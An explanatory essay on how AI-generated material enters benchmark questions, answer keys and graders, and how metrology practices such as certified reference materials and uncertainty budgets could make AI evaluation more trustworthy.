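# Trusted reference standards for evaluating AI when data is increasingly synthetic

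## Ground truth, reference standards and synthetic data

A reference standard is an object or material with a well-established value, such as a steel weight or a solution of known strength, that people use to check other measurements. Metrology, the science of measurement, covers how to make reference standards, how to link everyday instruments to them and how much uncertainty remains afterwards. Tests of artificial intelligence rely on something similar. An evaluator wants to compare a system's outputs with the *ground truth*, the correct answers or labels, but has only an *answer key*, the test's recorded reference answers, which can contain errors.

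People used to write nearly all test questions and answer keys, and they knew more than the systems they were testing. Both are becoming less true. AI models now write test questions, help label data and grade answers. The web, where testers get much of their material, contains more and more *synthetic data*, which is text, images, labels or other data produced by an AI system or a simulation rather than recorded from people or the world. If AI supplies the answers used to judge AI, a high score may show only that two systems agree. What must remain independent of AI systems for their scores to mean something, and who could maintain it?

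### From a question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of expert knowledge with 2,500 questions, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled from submissions by nearly 1,000 specialists. Put simply, one question is about a pair of small oval bones in hummingbirds, embedded in the sheet of tissue that attaches a tail muscle. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons this bone supports, and the answer is a single number. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how a question gets into the test.

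The contributor submits the question, the answer and a written rationale, along with a name and an institution. Several AI models then attempt the question, and it is dropped if they can answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field help the contributor improve the remaining questions. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers decide which to accept. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and review cut these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set. When a system is tested, another AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares its final answers with the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the percentage of matches.

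Trust in the answer key depends first on the contributor, who has to know the tail anatomy of hummingbirds or have read someone who does. It also depends on the reviewers, though a zoologist can judge whether the question is clear and the rationale plausible without ever having dissected a hummingbird. The grader matters less, since comparing two numbers is easy. The key is good if somebody looked at the bird and counted correctly, and the final percentage doesn't show whether that happened.

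The difficulty filter can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A question passes when the models' answers differ from the contributor's, which happens when the models are wrong but also when the contributor is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes those 760 and keeps the other 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer does not match a wrong key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before the reviewers, who have to catch them, see any questions.

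Some faulty questions remained in HLE. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified* and could confirm only 668 questions as they stood. They revised 1,143, some only in the rationale, and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The key's answer was less than 1, on the ground that computer hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. But the algorithm accepts a proposal with probability min(1, *P*<sub>target</sub>/*P*<sub>draft</sub>), which is exactly 1 when the two probabilities are equal, so a system that answered correctly was marked wrong.

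With the revised questions and keys, accuracy rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they scored, but its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, in line with its rivals. They also used AI models to cross-check answers and propose repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. The corrected key is therefore probably much better than the old one, but not fully independent of AI.

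### A kitchen scale and its weight

Metrology has terms for most of what went wrong there, and a kitchen scale can illustrate them. When a cook weighs flour, its mass is the *measurand*. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* discusses the definition of a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". Because the definition depends on intention, whoever measures must first decide and state what they intend to measure.

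To check the scale, the cook puts a certified 500 g weight on it five times and reads 503, 502, 504, 503 and 503 g. (These figures, and the ones that follow, are invented.) On average the scale reads 3 g too high, and this steady excess is its *bias*. The readings also scatter around their average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 g, because of *random error*. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of random error but not the bias, so the average of a thousand readings would be very precise but still about 3 g too high. In metrology, *accuracy* means closeness to the true value, so both bias and random error reduce it.

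Comparing the scale with the weight is *calibration*, and it yields a correction: near 500 g, subtract 3 g. (AI researchers also use the word for something else, namely whether a model that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.) Some doubt survives the correction, and metrologists express this *uncertainty* as a standard deviation, the standard uncertainty *u*. For a single weighing of flour the cook has to combine the scatter of one reading (0.7 g), the uncertainty of the correction, which rests on five readings (0.7/√5, or about 0.3 g), and the uncertainty on the weight's own certificate (say 0.01 g). Independent contributions combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

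*u* = √(0.7² + 0.3² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.76 g

Doubling this gives the expanded uncertainty, *U* ≈ 1.5 g. A reading of 503 g therefore means 500 g, give or take 1.5 g, with roughly 95% confidence.

A weight can be trusted because a calibration laboratory has compared it with a better weight, whose mass goes back through further comparisons to a national standard. A national metrology institute maintains that standard. In Britain this is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes the job as keeping the country's measurement standards and linking them, at stated levels of confidence, to the International System of Units. Since 2019 the kilogram in that system has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, so the chain ends in a constant of nature. A documented, unbroken chain of this sort,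 with the uncertainty of each link, is called *traceability*. For chemical measurements, such as the lead content of a batch of flour, a *certified reference material* takes the place of the weight. This is a sufficiently uniform and stable material that comes with a certified value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability.

AI testing has its own versions of all this, but most are poorly developed. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the AI centre at NIST, the American metrology institute, says that many evaluations never state precisely what they measured, which metrologists call the measurand. A developer may report "mathematical reasoning" when the test recorded the percentage of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, which may not be the same thing. The word "accuracy" can cause similar confusion. A terminology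 guide from the International Association of Geoanalysts (IAG) lists it among the everyday words to which metrology gives a special meaning, and AI researchers give it yet another, the share of outputs that match the answer key. A system can therefore have high accuracy in the AI sense on a test that is inaccurate in the metrological sense.

Random error gets more attention than bias. The HLE paper gives GPT-5's score as 25.3% ± 1.7. Chance variation over 2,500 questions accounts for the whole margin: 1.96 × √(0.253 × 0.747 / 2,500) ≈ 0.017. The margin doesn't allow for wrong answer keys, and the corrections by Zhai and colleagues moved the scores of comparable models by several times that much. Adding more questions of the same quality would have narrowed the margin without reducing the bias.

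Such errors used to do less harm. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs in the image test ImageNet and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. It argues that tests this noisy were defensible while models performed far worse than people. When models score near the maximum, evaluators can no longer tell a model's mistakes from errors in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular tests and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems, which faulty labels had hidden.

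Traceability is the weakest part. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes how test makers freeze their labels at release and others then copy them into new tests, mistakes included. A copied label has a chain behind it, in a sense, but nobody recorded the links or what could have gone wrong at each.

Answer keys also differ from weights because an answer such as "C" or "dog" names a class and has no size, so it cannot be off by an amount such as 3 g. Metrologists call a property without size a nominal property. The third edition of their vocabulary included an entry for the term, and the draft fourth edition from JCGM (2023), the committee responsible for the vocabulary, has a whole chapter on it. The percentage of answers that match the key is an ordinary quantity, however, so an evaluator can give it an uncertainty.

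### Leakage and reference contamination

People who test AI often say that a test is "contaminated", which can mean either of two faults. *Leakage* means that test items or answers are in the data a system learned from or can look up. *Reference contamination* means that test items, labels or answer keys contain AI output without any record of it.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that leakage pushes scores up. Wrong answer keys can help detect it, since a system is unlikely to reproduce someone else's mistake unless it has seen that mistake before. Land and Bikel ran 114 models on seven tests and picked out items whose keys the stronger models tended to reject. One reward model (a model that developers use to score other models' outputs) agreed with these suspect keys 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel treat this only as a warning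 sign. The model's developers had trained it on a very large mixture of public preference data, which may have overlapped with the tests, but tuning it towards these tests could have had the same effect.

Reference contamination can make a score too low or too high. Suppose an AI model wrote the answer key and got 10% of the answers wrong, and the system under test also gets 10% wrong, so its true accuracy is 90%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the system matches the key on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, which understates its accuracy. If they make the same mistakes, it matches the key on every question and scores 100%. The evaluator sees only the score and cannot recover the true 90% without a source of correct answers other than the two models.

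Because leakage and reference contamination are different faults, fixing one can worsen the other. Evaluators can fix leakage by using new questions, which existing systems cannot have memorised, and the cheap way to get thousands of them is to ask an AI model. But then a model has written the questions and perhaps the answer key as well. If the test circulates without a note saying so, the evaluator has replaced leakage with reference contamination.

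*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular multiple-choice test, for which AI models wrote additional wrong options. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct option is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong one. The tested systems split between the two right answers, which lowered accuracy and made the question look harder than it was.

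The simplest way to be sure that no AI wrote or edited a question is to use one published before capable language models existed. But such a question has been on the web for years, where developers collect training data, so the model being tested may have been trained on it.

### What is wrong with synthetic data, and what is not

Synthetic data is not bad in itself. A ten-line program can produce a million multiplication problems with correct answers, and 347 × 29 is 10,063 whether a person or a program wrote the question. A simulated street scene comes with the exact position of every simulated car, which no human labeller could supply for a photograph, although the simulation may not resemble a real street.

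AI output can also make good test material when people check it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic-language tests, found that tests people had helped to create, translate or verify were clearly better than tests without such human involvement. IcelandicQA, a question-and-answer set generated by a language model and then checked and corrected by people, was clearly among the better tests, although some invalid items remained. On ImageNet, a language model alone labelled images better than crowd workers without substantial training, and people working with a model did better than either.

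The trouble comes from errors that the reference shares with the system under test. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* concedes this about its own method: judging labels by whether a group of models agrees on them risks building the models' common biases into the reference. Unknown origin is harmful for a related reason. An evaluator who knows that a certain model wrote the key can be wary of scores from that model's relatives, and can pay people to check a sample. One who does not know where the key came from has no reason to do either. (Model collapse, the decline of models that developers train repeatedly on AI output, is a separate worry about training and not about tests.)

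For the hummingbird question, the outside reference has to be an anatomist's observation, together with a record that lets others find and check it. The cook's weight still has a mass of 500 g after everyone has read the certificate, but a test question becomes less useful once developers have seen the answer. Whoever keeps references for AI would therefore have to guard them and keep making new ones.

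No one has that job yet. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants in a conference on AI safety, observes that metrology has only recently been applied to assessing AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. NPL thinks institutes like itself should take on part of the work, since they are independent of the companies and already know how to maintain traceability. It also admits that rigorous metrology is slow, that the institutes have far less money and fewer staff than the big technology companies, and that they would be unwise to compete with them.

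## How AI output gets into test data and answer keys

AI output can enter a test at every stage. A test maker may collect web pages that a model wrote, pay annotators who consult a chatbot, ask people to check labels that a model proposed, or have a model write the questions or grade the answers. Researchers have measured some of these routes far better than others. Evaluators also need to know how often different models make the same mistakes, because these shared errors do the most damage.

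### Web text collected as human writing

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of the amount of AI text on the web. It uses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33% for pages wholly in English but about 6% for pages on .edu and .gov addresses.

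Web pages carry no reliable mark of who wrote them, so these figures come from detectors, programs that use patterns in the wording to estimate whether AI was involved. Detectors make many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector, Open Pangram, to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. But on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. It also caught only about 72% of AI text in English and 36% in other languages.

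Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 27% of English pages and the true share of AI pages is *p*. Then 0.27 = 0.72*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.33. The study's statistical model makes a similar correction for each kind of page, and uses a second detector on English text. It assumes the two detectors miss different texts. On one benchmark, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27, so the 24% estimate is probably a little low.

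*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same main detector but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for AI text the detector missed, but doing so would raise the figure to only 13% or 14%, which does not explain the whole gap between the two studies. Pew probably used a stricter cut-off, because the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in its 2021 samples, compared with 4.5% of older pages in English in the other study.

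New text, which test makers often use to avoid leakage, has the highest share of AI output. Pew found signs of AI on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite classified about half of new English articles as mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite's *Five Percent* reports that its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, so such errors can account for very little of that half.

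AI-generated text can make an answer key wrong when the key takes an answer from it, such as a date that a model made up, or when the text itself is the reference, as when an evaluator compares a system's translations with supposedly human ones. It doesn't by itself make the key to a reading-comprehension question wrong, because the answer is the same whoever wrote the passage.

### Annotators and survey respondents who use AI

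In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. To detect this, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and new ones from ChatGPT, which classified 97% to 99% of the test texts correctly. It also flagged none of the five summaries that keystroke records showed workers had typed without pasting anything. But the estimate is based on only 46 summaries, and summarising dense abstracts is a task that people tend to give to chatbots.

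A much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), used chat records instead of inferring AI use from the wording of answers. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, along with records of the studies these workers had completed, and looked for chats that took place during a study. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of 712,930 submissions. An AI model judged which chats had helped with the task, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample of 100 submissions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The true rate could be higher, since most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be lower for Prolific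 as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

That average is a poor guide to any single dataset. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If only a handful of people label a test, the answer key may therefore contain almost no AI output or a great deal. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly forbidding AI.

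Suspected AI use can differ greatly between survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, but could not confirm who had used a model. MTurk also had other problems, with 41% of its participants coming from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI brought the flagged share to zero, although again in a group of only 50.

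AI agents complete some online surveys with no person involved. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated respondents at rates of 11% to 16% on MTurk and 1% or less on the other platforms. Gordon works for Prolific, which had an interest in the result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a trial and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. The trial covered only five agents, and others may be harder to catch. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them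 in person. Careless people may also fail such tests, so these figures are better read as upper limits on the share of AI agents.

What researchers do on finding AI answers decides whether the answers become reference contamination. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Most of the 44 removed or labelled such answers, but six kept some in their data without special treatment, and anyone who reuses those datasets will take the answers for human ones. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in this survey too.)

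### Labels that a model proposes and people check

A cheaper way to label a test is to have a model propose the labels and pay people to check them. There is no good count of tests made this way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how the checking works in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They hired 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had suggested. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

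People accepted the suggestions so readily that the mix of tags in the answer key changed significantly. Language models scored significantly higher against the key made with suggestions than against the one made without them. The suggestions didn't save time, though the people who saw them felt more confident about their work.

These tags are matters of interpretation, so the assisted key may not have been worse than the unaided one, but it was no longer independent of the models it was supposed to test. When questions have one right answer, a careful checker has a firmer standard to check against. A hurried checker will probably still miss plausible mistakes, which are the kind language models make.

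### Questions that a model writes and answers that a model grades

Model-written questions are common, and test makers are often open about them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model tests from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these tests, 31% contained questions or other material generated by language models, and 48% used synthetic examples to make the test bigger. An AI model did at least some of the grading in 17%. The reviewers took this information from the papers themselves and did not use a detector, but they did have to interpret what they read. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The shares are probably higher today because models have become much cheaper and better.

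Even when a paper discloses that AI wrote its test questions, they can cause reference contamination if someone copies them without that disclosure. Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the tests they examined reused data from earlier ones.

An AI-written test can be unfair even when its origin is declared. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and to grade all three models' translations of those texts into English. On average, each model ranked itself first. When an unrelated program did the grading, the models' advantage on their own texts shrank but did not disappear, so both the writing and the grading had contributed. Each model's texts resembled one another even when the topics differed, and a model seems to translate its own phrasing more easily.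 The effect was strongest in languages for which the models had little training text. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models tend to favour themselves in tests they generate, and traced this to several causes.

AI judges, models that grade the outputs of other systems, vary widely in how much they rely on an outside reference. In Humanity's Last Exam, the judge only checks whether a final answer matches the contributor's key. In other evaluations, the judge grades answers without a key, so its own judgment serves as the key.

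Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the second arrangement on multiple-choice questions with known official answers. They used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key and scored dozens of other models against it. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because they got credit for sharing its mistakes, and models from the judge's company often gained the most. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost a point whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

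### What a wrong key does to a score

A short calculation shows how wrong keys can reverse a ranking. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, and *c* the system's accuracy on the questions where the key is right. On the faulty questions the system gets a point only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Call the chance of this *s*. Then

measured score = (1 − *e*)*c* + *es*

Suppose a model wrote the key for a test and got 5% of the answers wrong. System A is unrelated to that model, with *c* = 0.92 and *s* = 0.1. System B is slightly less accurate, with *c* = 0.90, but it is a close relative of the model that wrote the key and usually repeats its mistakes, so *s* = 0.8. Their scores are:

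A: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.879

B: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.895

The faulty key ranks the worse system, B, first. B repeats the key's mistake on 80% of the faulty questions, so it can be right on at most 20% of them. With a corrected key, B would score at most 0.865 and A at least 0.874, whatever else the systems answered on those questions.

If the wrong keys were random slips instead, such as typing errors, neither system would be especially likely to match them. With *s* = 0.1 for both, A would still score 0.879, but B would score 0.860. Random errors reduce both scores and narrow the gap a little, from 2 points to 1.9, but they leave the better system in front. An evaluator who knew roughly how many keys were wrong could even correct for them. Shared errors do more harm because *s* differs from one system to another. In general, B overtakes A when

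*e*(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) > (1 − *e*)(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>)

With the values of *c* and *s* above, this happens once about 2.8% of the keys are wrong. That is a small share, given how many faulty questions audits of popular tests have found.

A larger test would make the wrong ranking look more reliable. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin on the difference between A and B is nearly 3 points, so a sensible evaluator would treat B's 1.6-point lead as a tie. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points, and B's lead looks statistically significant.

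### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements by Kim and colleagues help to judge whether *s* = 0.8 is realistic. A system matches a wrong key only if it gets the question wrong and picks the same wrong answer as the key. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

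Suppose that when the model that wrote the key is wrong, another model is also wrong 70% of the time (a guess, since this varies with the questions and the models). If the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, *s* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is slightly too low to put B ahead of A in the example, which requires an *s* above 0.48. So an *s* of 0.8 is plausible only for closely related models, such as the two Llama models in Kim and colleagues' data that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But if A were only one point more accurate than B, an *s* of 0.29 would be enough to put B ahead, and many unrelated models may reach that.

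The agreement can be even higher on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Having several models vote on the answer key therefore doesn't solve the problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

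Researchers have studied shared mistakes most closely in panels of AI judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, in the sense that their average error rate is as uncertain as that of so many judges with unrelated mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to judges that had to pick the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labelling products for online shops, did so for other tasks.

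| Panel | Source | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than 0.1%. A panel's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be. Panels are still useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

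The strongest judges in the table are also the most correlated. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes were unrelated. Wrong benchmark labels may explain part of this, because all these studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the label. If 4% of the labels were wrong, two good judges would usually both answer those items correctly and both be marked wrong. At a measured accuracy of 92%, this would produce a correlation of about 0.43 even if the judges' real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small open models. Those models were right only about 63% of the time, so bad labels could account for just a small part of their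 errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which found confident wrong answers shared between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on a small set of science questions, also lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

This problem affects comparisons between related and unrelated models less, since a wrong label should affect both kinds of pair in much the same way. The studies disagree about whether related models make more similar errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and Kim and colleagues also found that related models agree more. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main benchmark between three Gemini models (0.40) and leading models from different companies (0.42).

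If Hossain and colleagues are right about the leading models, a key written by one of them would give the others a similar *s*. The key might then rank them correctly but score them all too high. It would also be unfair to systems that make different mistakes, such as the small open models, whose errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

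### Model collapse

Training models on AI output can cause model collapse. A model's output contains some new errors and fewer rare cases than the data the model learned from. If developers train each generation of models only on the output of the previous one, these flaws accumulate until the models produce a narrow and distorted version of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that developers can avoid this by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. In the mathematical analysis in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, some damage generally remains unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. That condition would be hard to meet, because if synthetic data keeps accumulating, the real share shrinks towards zero instead, even if nobody deletes any real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues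 that collapse is not inevitable even when the real share shrinks in this way.

Keeping the real data may be enough to protect training, but it does not correct errors in a test's answer key. A model learns from all its training data together, so good examples can make up for bad ones. A test is different because it checks each answer against a single key, and a wrong key stays wrong however many other questions are sound. Detecting model collapse also requires a trustworthy test. *Strong Model Collapse* measures the damage as a model's error on real data, so someone must have set aside data they know is real.

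## Making a dataset into a certified reference material

Food laboratories test liver for cadmium, a toxic metal. To check its method, a laboratory can measure the cadmium in ERM-BB185, a powdered cattle liver from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and compare the result with the certified value of 0.280 ± 0.014 mg/kg. An AI evaluator could similarly use a test dataset that comes with a statement of what it measures, how far to trust the answer key and when to stop using it.

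The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for making such materials. ISO 17034 lists what a producer must do to count as competent. ISO 33405 (ISO, 2024), which replaced an older guide, explains how to do the technical work. The liver material, from 2019, follows the predecessors of both standards, but the main steps are the same.

### The production steps

A producer starts by defining the measurand. The Joint Research Centre's *The certification of the mass fractions of elements in bovine liver* (2019) defines it as the mass of each of seven elements per kilogram of dry liver. "Dry" needs a definition too, because different ways of drying can give different results. A laboratory has to heat a separate portion at 103 °C until it stops losing weight. For a test dataset, the producer needs to define what counts as a correct answer and what the overall score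 means, such as the share of items a system gets right in one attempt without web access.

The next step is to prepare the material. The centre bought about 90 kg of liver from a Belgian slaughterhouse, cut it with ceramic knives, freeze-dried it and ground it in a mill lined with titanium, since stainless steel could have added metals to the powder. It then mixed the powder for an hour and filled the vials. A dataset producer collects questions or images and tries to keep AI output out of them. This producer has to depend much more on records, because AI text leaves no reliable trace, whereas a chemist can measure stray manganese in the finished powder.

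The vials must also be alike for the certificate to be true of every one. The centre picked 13 vials from across the batch and had a laboratory measure four samples from each. Any differences in cadmium between vials were too small to separate clearly from the scatter of the measurements. The centre therefore allowed 0.36% for them, the largest difference that the scatter could have hidden.

Copies of a file are easier to check, because a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether two copies are identical. But differences reappear if evaluators run only part of the test to save money. Suppose a system gets 80% of 1,000 items right. Its scores on random selections of 200 items would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and bringing that below 1 point would take about 620 items. Similarly, a laboratory must use at least 400 mg of the liver powder, because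 a smaller amount may not represent the vial.

To test stability, the centre kept some vials at 60 °C, as hot as a parcel can get in summer, for up to four weeks, and others at 18 °C for up to two years. It moved each vial to −20 °C when its time was up, so that the laboratory could measure each set in one session and would not mistake drift in its instrument for a change in the liver. Neither set showed a significant trend in cadmium. The centre still allowed 0.12% for transport and 0.79% for storage, again because scatter could have hidden a small change.

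A test can become unreliable even though its file does not decay. Correct answers change when the world does, developers may get hold of the items, and an update to the grading software can shift every score. A producer can recheck the answers at intervals and freeze the software, but no short experiment can predict leakage. Chemists can heat a material to learn in weeks what might happen to it over years, because heat speeds up chemical change in a fairly predictable way. Leakage depends on what people do with the test.

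Assigning the value is usually the most expensive step. Eleven laboratories measured the liver, each producing six results per method over at least two days. The centre also sent each laboratory an unidentified sample of the previous liver material. It excluded six sets of results because the laboratory missed the known value of that hidden sample. The centre never rejected a result on statistical grounds alone. One laboratory's lead results were four times as high as everyone else's, but the centre excluded them only after the laboratory repeated the work and got a figure twice as high, which pointed to a faulty method.

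A dataset producer can copy much of this. Several experts answer each item separately, and the producer mixes in items whose answers are already well established. An expert who fails those items should go, but one who merely disagrees with the majority should stay, since a lone dissenter is sometimes right. AI models are poor stand-ins for the eleven laboratories because they share too many mistakes. (Experts are only one source of correct answers, and for some items there are better ones.)

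The producer then combines the uncertainties:

*u*<sub>CRM</sub> = √(*u*<sub>char</sub>² + *u*<sub>hom</sub>² + *u*<sub>stab</sub>²)

Here *u*<sub>char</sub> is the uncertainty from assigning the value (ISO calls this step characterisation), *u*<sub>hom</sub> comes from differences between units and *u*<sub>stab</sub> from possible change over time. For cadmium, the averages from the nine accepted sets of results had a standard deviation of 0.0183 mg/kg. Dividing by √9 gives 0.0061 mg/kg, or 2.17% of the certified value. Stability has two parts, transport and storage, so the sum is

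√(2.17² + 0.36² + 0.12² + 0.79²) ≈ 2.34%

Doubling this gives 4.7% of 0.280, or about 0.013 mg/kg, which the centre rounds up to 0.014. Disagreement between laboratories accounts for 86% of the sum under the square root, so mixing the powder for longer would hardly have reduced the uncertainty.

The same formula can apply to a test score, with each term in percentage points. However, it assumes that errors could raise or lower the score, and wrong answer keys mostly lower the scores of good systems. An evaluator should correct for that bias before applying the formula, and include only the remaining uncertainty under the square root. The stability term is harder to estimate because nobody has a well-founded figure for the risk that a test will leak next year.

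The last step is to issue the certificate, with instructions for use. The centre recommends the liver for checking methods and advises against calibrating instruments with it. Under the centre's rule, a laboratory passes if its result differs from the certified value by no more than the expanded uncertainty of that difference. Suppose a laboratory finds 0.300 mg/kg of cadmium with a standard uncertainty of 0.008. The certified value has a standard uncertainty of 0.007, so the expanded uncertainty of the difference is 2 × √(0.008² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.021. The actual difference is 0.020, so the laboratory just passes.

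### Certifying a category

Most answer keys hold categories rather than amounts like the cadmium in liver. ISO (2024) leaves the statistics for reference materials with categorical values out of ISO 33405 and refers producers to a companion standard, ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024). One example in ISO 33406 is the species of a maple tree, which has more than 160 possible values.

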